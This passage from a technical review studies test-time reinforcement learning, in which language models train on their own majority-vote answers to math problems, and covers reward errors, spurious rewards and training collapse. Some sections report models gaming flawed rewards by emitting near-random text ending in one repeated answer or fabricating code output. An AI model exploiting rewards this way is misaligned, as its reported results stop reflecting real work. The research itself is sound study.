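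Shen and colleagues give an example with more agreement, in which 18 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. Only the last 4 get the right reward, so reward accuracy is 12.5%. GRPO gives each of the 18 an advantage of about 0.88 and each correct solution about −1.13.

In the MATH-500 run, reward accuracy, measured against the gold answers, was 94.67% over the first 15 of the 90 updates and 94.21% over the last 15, so more training did not make the rewards more accurate. False positives (wrong solutions with a reward of 1) outnumbered false negatives (correct solutions with a reward of 0) in every 15-update window and made up 82% of the errors in the last one.

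Some imbalance is inevitable because a false majority has at least as many votes as the correct answer, so it produces at least as many false positives as false negatives. The ratio is more informative. At 82%, more than four wrong solutions were rewarded for every correct one that went unrewarded. Shen and colleagues also published counts for complete runs, including two with Llama, which give the following shares.

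| Model and questions | Reward accuracy | Positive rewards that went to wrong answers | Reward errors that were false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 94.1% | 7% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.7% | 29% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC | 61.5% | 48% | 99% |

On AMC, almost half of Llama's positive rewards went to wrong answers. False negatives were rare because the model hardly ever gave the correct answer to a question with a wrong label. Even with better labels, there would have been few correct answers to reward on those questions.

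One MATH-500 problem asks for the smallest integer $x$ at which $\sqrt{x-1}/(x-2)$ is defined. The answer is 1, since $x$ must be at least 1 and can't be 2, but a common mistake gives 3. After TTRL, all 32 of the Qwen model's samples gave 3. Shen and colleagues chose this problem as a striking case, and most questions did not end this way. But average accuracy rose by almost 48 points in the same run, and a reader who saw only that average could not detect this failure.

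### Step rewards learned from the vote

The basic form of TTRL gives every token of a solution the same advantage, so it discourages valid steps in a rejected solution along with the rest. PRIME, which Zuo and colleagues also tried with TTRL, adds token rewards from a reward model trained on the same majority-vote verdicts, so each step gets its own score.

All the information about correctness in these scores comes from the verdicts. To predict the verdicts, the reward model has to give higher scores to text that is more common in accepted solutions than in rejected ones. In the earlier version of the handshake example, where the model wrote the mistaken five-hands step half the time, that step appears in about 94% of the solutions ending in 15 and 10% of the others. The valid four-hands step appears in about 6% of the solutions ending in 15 and 52% of the others. If 15 is the majority answer,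 a reward model that learns this pattern will give the mistaken step a high score and the valid step a low one.

PRIME can thus locate the step that best predicts the majority answer, but it can't check whether that answer is correct. The changing vote is also a problem, because if the majority moves from 15 to 12, the reward model has to reverse what it learned about both steps.

The small MATH-500 test described earlier reveals little about these problems because most majority answers there are right. Repeating the test on AIME and checking the step scores against human labels would be more informative.

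### Gains from random rewards

The strongest reason to doubt the TTRL results is that some Qwen models improve even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of math problems with five kinds of reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before this training.

| Solutions that get a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
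|---|---|
| Those that match the gold answer | 29.1 |
| Those that match the majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those that match a false majority, using only questions that have one | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The majority answers came from 64 samples of the original model and stayed fixed, unlike in TTRL. The third reward used only false majorities, the labels that ought to do the most harm, but training on it still gave over 80% of the gain from gold answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the rewarded solutions contained mostly sound reasoning. Such rewards also encourage the model to finish with a readable answer.

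To explain the effect of random rewards, they point to a habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, though it couldn't run it, and these solutions were much more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

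Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much an update changes each token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should have no effect on average, because good and bad solutions are equally likely to get them. With their limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore holds back increases in rare tokens more than in common ones, so training favors the tokens the model already tends to produce. When they turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and different runs got better or worse by chance.

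This explanation is disputed. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe two alternatives in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of reward errors. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that training with random rewards or false majorities raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score but was unstable on newly constructed problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

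The other possible explanation is that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because fewer of their rewarded solutions are wrong. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical stored solutions with identical random rewards. The results still differed, which suggests that the state of the model being trained matters too.

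All of these explanations weaken the evidence from TTRL's best results. The largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, where random rewards also raise accuracy. In the comparison by Shao and colleagues, rewarding majority answers raised MATH-500 accuracy by only 5.7 points more than random rewards did. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards without gold answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewards based on gold answers did clearly better.

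### Results on other model families

Random rewards rarely help Llama models on mathematics, so gains from vote-based training there are better evidence that the vote itself is useful. Random rewards can help on other tasks, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they improved Llama on two groups of reasoning tasks. Results from vote-based training on other model families conflict.

Shao and colleagues ran the published TTRL code on ten models. The Qwen models improved strongly, but with few exceptions the Llama and OLMo models did not. The researchers used the original settings for every model, which may have put the new models at a disadvantage. In their main experiment with fixed labels, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with gold answers.

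Zuo and colleagues had more success. Besides the Llama result in the table, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 61.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 40.8% to 51.0% for Mistral-Nemo and from 42.3% to 52.4% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME, where it had few correct majorities to learn from.

These gains were measured on the training questions. Fang and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH training set and tested it on other questions. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 49.8% with majority answers and to 49.7% with gold answers. Even gold answers barely helped, so this is weak evidence about the vote. The evidence is stronger on TabMWP, a set of word problems with tables, where accuracy rose from 46.4% to 72.4% with majority answers and to 69.9% with gold answers. In a related experiment on questions the model wrote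 itself, removing a difficulty filter caused training to collapse.

The Llama results make it unlikely that TTRL works only through the peculiarities of Qwen models, but their 39-point gap on AMC suggests that TTRL's near-equality with gold answers on Qwen doesn't carry over to every model. A random-reward control would help separate the value of the vote from the general effects of training. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families. Such tests are far from standard practice, and Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

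## Why wrong labels can cancel out during training

On its own, a question with a false majority can only teach the model to repeat a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues extend this view to a whole training set, for a variant of TTRL that learns from pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. They prove that the trained model's true error is at most its training error, plus the share of questions with a false majority, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Adding questions does not reduce the false-majority term. But this is an upper limit, and training often does much better. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the accuracy of its 64-sample vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, which means many questions that started with a false majority ended with a correct one.

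*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains that wrong labels can cancel out because each update adds up the gradients of hundreds of questions and applies the sum to weights that all the questions share. A gradient is a list of small changes, one per weight, that would make the rewarded solutions more likely. Suppose the false majority on the handshake question comes from overlooking partners, and the one on an algebra question from dropping a minus sign. The two wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, so over many questions such errors largely cancel, while correct labels add up because they push partly in the same direction. Cancellation concerns the rewards that are wrong, so it is separate from lucky hits, where a wrong label still produces the right reward.

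A question's own label has little influence on how the model answers it. In a batch of 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for only about 0.1% of the change in two Qwen3 models' output on that question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of them.

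### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the summed gradient when GRPO rewards the gold answers, and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the sum for the same solutions when it rewards the majority answers. The two differ only because of questions with a false majority. Any such difference splits into a part along the gold update and a part perpendicular to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp, \qquad R = \frac{\|E_\perp\|}{\|G_{\text{gold}}\|}.$$

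The number $\beta$ measures shrinkage. With $\beta = 0.2$, the vote update moves the model 80% as far in the gold direction as the gold update would, much like lowering the learning rate. $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, and $R$ is its size relative to the gold update. With no shrinkage, if $R = 0.25$, the update points about 14 degrees away from the gold direction.

The size of $R$ depends on how the errors add up. If you take $B$ steps in the same direction, your distance from the start grows in proportion to $B$, so a hundred one-meter steps take you 100 meters away. If the directions are random, the distance typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$, so the same hundred steps take you only about 10 meters away. If the steps share only a weak common direction, the distance grows like $\sqrt{B}$ at first and like $B$ after around $B = 1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average cosine between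 pairs of steps (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones).

Now suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have a false majority. Let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between pairs of errors and between pairs of gold gradients, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ their typical lengths. Then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

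If the errors share no direction ($\rho_e = 0$), $R$ goes to zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. Otherwise, $R$ can't fall below $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, however large the batch. The table shows $R$ when 40% of questions have a false majority, with $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$.

| Questions in the batch | Errors share no direction | Errors are as aligned as gold gradients |
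|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The result covers only errors in the update's direction, but wrong labels can also shrink the update and remove most of the useful signal. If each gold reward flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. It points in the right direction for any flip rate below 50%, but it shrinks to 40% of the length of $G_{\text{gold}}$ at a 30% flip rate and to zero at 50%.

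### Comparing vote and gold updates

Wilson and colleagues tested the theory on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, before any reinforcement learning. They stored a compressed gradient for every sampled solution, so they could use the same solutions to compute the update for any reward.

Even two gold updates from separate halves of the questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. To correct for this, the researchers took the cosine $X$ between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, and divided it by $\sqrt{YZ}$. Here $Y$ is the cosine between the two gold updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between the two vote updates. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, $X = 0.834$, $Y = 0.842$ and $Z = 0.831$, so the corrected cosine is about 1.00.

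Across the five models, the estimated cosines were between 0.997 and 1.013. (A true cosine can't exceed 1, but these estimates can because they are ratios of noisy estimates.) The uncertainty was largest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the true value could be as low as 0.92. The errors also had almost no direction in common. On questions where the majority answer from Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong, the average cosine between errors was 0.0002, compared with 0.0066 for gold gradients and 0.0007 for random rewards.

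These comparisons leave out every question on which all 16 solutions get the same gold reward, since such a question has no gold gradient. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that excludes 92 of 256 questions, including those that no sampled solution solved. When the researchers included these questions, the corrected cosine barely changed (0.985), but $R$ rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The vote update also grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update.

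Those figures imply that the part of the vote update along the gold direction also grew, from 1.06 to 1.44 times the gold update. All the added signal came from questions where none of the model's solutions was correct, so the vote could only reward wrong answers. The gold and vote updates therefore probably have something in common besides correctness. Both may push the model to finish with a readable answer, since a third of the untrained model's solutions had none.

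Wilson and colleagues flipped gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base to separate the effect of the error rate from that of the errors' structure. They chose solutions either at random or by length, taking the reward from the longest correct solutions and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the corrected cosine similarity between the resulting updates and the gold update.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
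|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Flipping even 30% of the rewards at random leaves the direction of the update intact, while flipping the same number by the length rule turns the update slightly against the gold direction. Majority voting got 7.5% of the rewards wrong on these solutions, and its update had a cosine of 0.997 with the gold update, so its errors behaved like random flips.

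Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in complete training runs on decimal arithmetic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Moderate random errors in the rewards delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. They then rewarded every solution that contained a certain word, even if it was wrong. With "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% in a run with correct rewards. With "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write code it couldn't run and to make up the output. Accuracy collapsed even though very few solutions contained "python" at first.

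In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. But they also describe how Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, although the formula for random flips predicts only slower learning at that rate. With flips on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips.

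### Twenty steps of training

Two training runs can start with matching updates and still produce different models, so Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with gold answers and once with majority answers. Each step used 256 questions and 16 solutions per question.

The test set, MATH-500, was almost entirely separate from the training questions. Of its 134 hardest problems, 66 had a false majority before training. After 20 training steps with majority answers as labels, 13 of the 66 (19.7%) had a correct majority. Drawing new samples from the trained model without further training corrected only 7.3% of false majorities, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Only 3 of the 68 problems that started with a correct majority lost it. Since the model didn't train on these problems, the corrections must have come from what it learned on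 other questions.

Training on gold answers still improved majority-vote accuracy much more than training on majority answers did. On all of MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority answers and to 84.5% with gold answers. The gains in single-sample accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with majority answers and 26.2 with gold answers. This suggests that training on majority answers mostly made the model give the answers it already favored more consistently.

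Larger batches don't seem to close the gap. Doubling the batch to 512 questions left gold ahead by a similar amount at step 10, though the difference was within the margin of error. This may be partly because errors build up from one step to the next. If the errors of successive updates shared no direction, their sum over $T$ steps would grow roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. Over the nine steps measured, it grew like $T^{0.59}$, compared with $T^{0.54}$ when the researchers randomly reversed the sign of each step's error. The sum of the gold updates grew like $T^{0.76}$. The errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk, but nine steps are too few to show what happens over hundreds.

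The training evidence is limited in other ways too. It comes from two runs per reward on one model, from a family that can improve even with random rewards. At step 10, even gold updates from separate halves of the questions hardly agreed, so the researchers couldn't estimate the corrected cosine. They have no explanation for the low agreement. They also compared raw gradients, but the optimizer rescales each weight's change, which can alter the update's direction.

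### Shared misconceptions and repeated questions

Wilson and colleagues expect cancellation to fail when many questions lead to the same mistake. If a model overlooks excluded pairs in problems about handshakes, tournaments and seating plans, the wrong labels all reinforce that mistake, and a larger batch only adds more of them. The MATH-500 results provide little evidence about this case, because competition problems cover many topics and the errors on them are varied. Errors in a training set from one narrow field could easily have more in common.

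Errors can also become shared across questions during training. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on majority votes eventually gave the same final answer to every question in a batch, and even across batches. They attribute this to the model learning to earn rewards by making popular answers more likely regardless of the question. Such errors push the model in the same direction on every question, so they don't cancel out.

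The second predicted failure occurs when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly, because it receives the same wrong labels each time and their effects can add up. Experiments by Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fit this prediction. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on fixed labels, some of which were the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% were wrong, and the gap grew steadily to 9.8 points when all were wrong. The labels were both fixed and repeated, so the experiment can't show which of the two lowered accuracy.

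Keeping labels fixed can by itself weaken training. Wilson and colleagues relabeled solutions from step 20 with the untrained model's majority answers. These labels were nearly as accurate as current ones (33% against 35% correct), but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for current labels.

Zhu and Kang also cast doubt on the 24.1-point gain that Shao and colleagues reported from training only on false majorities. They rechecked the labels and found that at least 16% were correct. A model trained without those correct labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

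Other evidence goes against the prediction about repetition. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority answers for 600 updates, using question sets of different sizes. The model never collapsed with 32 questions, even though each one appeared 600 times. It did collapse with 512 or more, including the largest set, where each question appeared only about once. The researchers suggest that the model can memorize answers to a few questions without changing much else.

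A further test used 32 questions on which the winning answer in the model's original vote was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 updates, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. Cancellation can't be the main reason, because there were almost no correct labels to offset the wrong ones. Repetition had entrenched the wrong answers on the training questions without preventing improvement on the two benchmarks.

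### Cancellation in process reward models

It isn't known whether wrong labels cancel in the same way when they train a PRM. No one seems to have tested this with labels from a majority vote, and Zhu and Kang leave PRMs to future work. Any answer is therefore an inference from related experiments.

If the majority answer to a question is wrong, every step in that question's solutions is labeled using the same wrong answer. Ten solutions with ten steps each give 100 labels, but the label errors all come from that one answer, so more solutions to the same question won't average them out. The errors may still cancel across questions, as they did in TTRL, which also uses one majority answer for all the solutions to a question.

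Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) provide some support from programming tasks in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B with 10% of test results reversed. When they reversed all the results for a question together, the final score was 0.883, almost the same as the 0.884 without errors. When they reversed individual results independently, the score was 0.852. However, they chose new questions to corrupt on every pass, whereas a false majority in a PRM's training data stays wrong.

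Errors in the step labels used to train a process reward model (PRM) would be fairly harmless if they were independent. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes the case where each step label flips with probability $\eta$. A step that deserves a positive label with probability $q$ then gets one with probability $(1-2\eta)q + \eta$. With $\eta = 0.2$, 0.8 becomes 0.68 and 0.1 becomes 0.26, so the scores move closer together but keep their order. The paper notes that real errors depend on the step.

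Monte Carlo labels have dependent errors even with gold answers. The self-correction that Xie and colleagues and Ding and colleagues describe makes bad steps look good across many questions, so a larger training set won't remove that bias.

False majorities would add another shared error. A step's average vote score over all the sampled solutions equals the majority answer's vote share, while its average gold score equals the share of correct solutions. A false majority has at least as many votes as the correct answer, so it never lowers the average score and usually raises it. In the earlier handshake example, the average is 0.48 instead of 0.24. GRPO removes this error by subtracting each question's average reward, but ordinary PRM training doesn't. A PRM trained on the vote would therefore tend to score steps too high on hard questions. It might still rank solutions to the same question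 correctly, but it would be worse at deciding whether a step is wrong.

Wrong labels are more dangerous when one misconception produces many of the false majorities, because those labels would all train the PRM to rate the same bad step as correct.

A direct test would apply Wilson and colleagues' gradient comparison to a PRM, using vote labels and gold labels for the same steps. It would show whether errors in the vote labels push the gradient in a common direction before anyone trains a PRM on those labels, and it would need only questions with known answers.

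## How repeated training entrenches a wrong answer

Wrong labels can cancel out across many questions, but a question that is repeated in training gets the same wrong label each time. After training, a Qwen model answered 3 in all 32 samples for a MATH-500 problem whose correct answer is 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that before training the model had answered 3 in 45% of its samples, 1 in 40% and something else in 15%. The majority answer is 3, so training rewards it. If a round of training multiplies the weight of the leading answer by 1.5, the weights become 67.5, 40 and 15. Dividing by their total of 122.5 gives 55%, 33% and 12%, and the next vote is drawn from these new percentages.

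| Rounds of training | Wrong answer (3) | Right answer (1) | Other answers | Chance that 1 wins the next 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% | about 33% |
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 12% | about 2% |
| 2 | 65% | 26% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 86% | 10% | 4% | practically none |
| 10 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.6% | practically none |

Luck matters a great deal in the first round. If the right answer, 1, happens to win the first vote, its share rises to 50% while the share of 3 falls to 37.5%, and the loop then favors 1. Two rounds later, such a reversal is almost impossible.

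Researchers knew this problem from image classification, where networks had long trained on their own predictions for unlabeled images. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) use the term confirmation bias for a network's overfitting to its own wrong labels, which makes it more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct. With 4,000 labeled images of ten kinds of objects, they cut the error rate from 11.4% to 7.2% by training on blends of two images and their labels, which makes a network less confident. They also included some images with true labels in every batch, which TTRL can't do because it has no true labels.

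### The effect of a question's own votes

He and colleagues analyze the loop mathematically. They start from a common training objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. For a fixed majority answer, the best possible model multiplies the probability of every solution ending in that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. If the majority answer had probability $p$ before, it now has

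$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The factor of 1.5 in the example corresponds to $\beta \approx 2.5$. Actual training uses a much smaller penalty or none. At $\beta = 0.005$, a value that He and colleagues tried, the factor is $e^{200}$, so fully optimizing the model for a single vote would give the winner practically all the probability. A real update makes only a small part of that change.

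Their theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that each update makes some minimum amount of progress. Under these assumptions, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1, and the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per update. Solutions that end in the majority answer keep their relative frequencies, so the theorem gives no reason to expect better reasoning among them. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* contains a similar result for the model's most probable answer. The same mechanism applies to other behavior. Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that TTRL can amplify unsafe behavior that a model already has.

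To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples and reached at least 98.5% after 50 updates. Between updates 15 and 20, its odds grew by roughly 50% to 60% per update, so the factor of 1.5 in the example is realistic for a question trained alone.

They also trained separately on 25 problems, this time rewarding solutions that the model itself gave a high probability. The model's most likely solution went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only reinforced the model's initial answer.

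A vote of 1,024 samples almost guarantees that the winner never changes, but votes in normal training are smaller. With eight samples, the usual number in these experiments, the right answer in the example would win the first vote about 44% of the time. This may be one reason larger votes made training fail sooner. Runs with 32 samples per question collapsed within 180 updates and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger signal that a larger vote gives the majority answer.

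The theorem also treats each question as if the model trained on nothing else. But Wilson and colleagues found that in large batches, a question's own label has little influence. If the model settled on the first majority answer to every question, its accuracy on single samples would move to the accuracy of the original vote and stay there.

Actual runs can do better than that because training on other questions corrects some of the original majority answers. In an appendix, He and colleagues report that single samples after TTRL beat the starting model's 1,024-sample vote by 11.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 17.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version. (They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the accuracies after training are identical to those Zuo and colleagues reported for AMC.) Runs can also end up far below the original vote, which the theorem doesn't explain either.

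### Rise and collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers to questions from three sets and tested it on other competition problems. Accuracy peaked at about double its starting level with each set. With MATH and with past AIME problems, the peak matched that of training on gold answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with gold answers, then fell sharply. Accuracy also fell sharply when training on MATH continued beyond two passes.

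As accuracy fell, the average vote share and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This earns a perfect reward without any mathematics, because all samples for a question agree. Arazo and colleagues describe a similar tendency in image networks, which can assign every image to one class. They discourage it with a penalty that assumes all classes are equally common. Open mathematics questions have no known distribution of answers on which to base such a penalty.

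He and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. At first, majority answers worked as well as gold answers or better. Later, the average vote share kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. The team varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but nearly every setting eventually failed. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence did no better in the long run, and some made the model write very short or repetitive solutions. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the vote fell sharply when three Qwen models trained on majority answers to MATH questions.

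Labels that change during training contribute to the collapse, because the model can shift the target toward the answer it can repeat most easily. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the labels from the original model and kept them fixed, training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. With fixed labels, a model that answers 0 to everything gains little, since it is rewarded only where the original majority answer was 0. Fixed labels may weaken learning later on, however, because Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the untrained model lost much of their useful signal after 20 steps.

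Training too long on old votes can ruin a model even if the labels never change. He et al. sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions, computed the rewards once and made 1,024 updates with the same solutions. The average vote share reached 100%, and accuracy on three benchmarks fell to zero. The test was deliberately extreme, since normal training keeps drawing new solutions from the current model.

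### Repeated questions and fresh questions

Training on a small question set is surprisingly safe. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and saw no collapse. The model settled on one fixed answer for nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all samples for a question agree, training on that question no longer changes the model. With a large set, training keeps reaching new questions on which the samples still disagree, so it continues to push the model toward agreement.

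He et al. found that training stayed stable with up to 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. Their explanation was that memorizing a few answers changes little else in the model. When they tested this, the KL divergence from the original model reached 0.057 with 32 questions, about half its value with 512. That gap is modest given how different the outcomes were, so it supports the explanation only weakly. In a more direct comparison, they used the same batch size to train on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and on the larger DAPO dataset. Accuracy rose and then held steady when they trained on AMC 2023, but it rose and then fell when they trained on DAPO.

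Wilson and colleagues expect wrong labels to do more damage when a model sees the same questions repeatedly. These results mostly concern a different kind of damage, so they conflict with that expectation less than they seem to. Repetition entrenches wrong answers to the training questions, as in the example at the start of this section. A long series of fresh questions gives each wrong label little influence, but it can teach the model a habit of agreeing with itself whether or not it is right. A small set therefore protects a model's other abilities better than it protects the answers to the questions in the set, which in TTRL are the questions the user wants answered.

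Training on wrong answers can even help with other questions, as the earlier test with 32 false majorities showed. In a smaller test, He and colleagues trained separately on six problems for which the most highly rewarded solution was usually wrong, and two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. However, these two were a favorable choice, because they were the two that the model had learned to solve when it trained on them directly.

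Batch size affects both kinds of damage. He et al. found that training was most stable when each update used all 64 questions in the batch, while updating on one question at a time led to collapse within 20 steps. They attribute this to rewards becoming outdated as the model changes within a batch. Another possible explanation is that when an update uses only one question, there are no others to cancel out the effect of a wrong label.

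### The starting model

Some models collapse much sooner than others. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on DAPO with majority answers, its reward accuracy was near zero by step 200. A model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while its instruction-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later.

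Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) saw a similar pattern in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, where they rewarded confident or short solutions instead of using votes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the start with all five rewards they tried, while two Qwen3 models improved substantially with four of them. Every run that improved eventually declined, so they always kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

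A model that starts out weak can still improve when trained on a small set of questions. Zuo and colleagues improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four benchmarks by training on each benchmark's own questions, but the same model eventually collapsed when He and colleagues trained it on the much larger DAPO set. Larger models aren't necessarily more stable. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, perhaps because a larger model learns to exploit a flawed reward faster.

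He and colleagues used these differences to test how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained the model on majority answers and recorded the Model Collapse Step, the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy can fall that low only if nearly all samples agree on wrong answers. For example, if 99.5% of the samples give the same wrong answer and the rest give other wrong answers, only the rest are correctly marked wrong, so reward accuracy is 0.5%.

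Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 when trained with gold answers. The time of collapse predicted these gains better than the gap between a model's accuracy on one sample and its chance of finding the right answer in 256 samples. Testing all seven models for collapse used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs. With the fastest settings, three models collapsed within 22 steps and four lasted between 112 and 195 steps. With only seven models, a strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between these two groups.

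Reward accuracy, as the researchers define it, compares the rewards from the vote with those from gold answers, even though they describe the test as needing no gold answers. Someone without an answer checker would need a substitute for this measure, such as the point at which the average vote share suddenly jumps.

### Questions that get worse while the average rises

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed each question through training because an average can hide the loop's effect on individual questions. It compared the fraction of correct samples in the first three checkpoints with the fraction in the last five. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the questions both early and late in training, newly learned only 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6%.

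A question counts as degraded if at least 50% of its samples were correct at the start and that share then fell by more than 20 percentage points. It counts as learned if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%. These definitions capture losses more readily than gains. A question that improves from 20% to 90% correct is classed as having no significant change, while one that drops from 95% to 70% counts as degraded, although its majority answer is still right. The second question also qualifies as reliably solved, so the categories overlap. The ratio of 31 degraded questions to each learned one therefore exaggerates the imbalance.

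The losses were largest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, where 53.8% of the questions degraded and 0.2% counted as learned. The reported average accuracy on single samples nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Stronger performance on already solved questions can't account for this rise, although Lin and colleagues give that explanation. The fraction of correct samples on the degraded questions fell by 0.63 on average, so its average can't have ended above 0.37. Another 36.4% of the questions started below 0.15 and showed no average change. Even if the model had answered all remaining questions perfectly, its accuracy would be at most about 35%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives at most 75%, while the reported accuracy is 81.0%.

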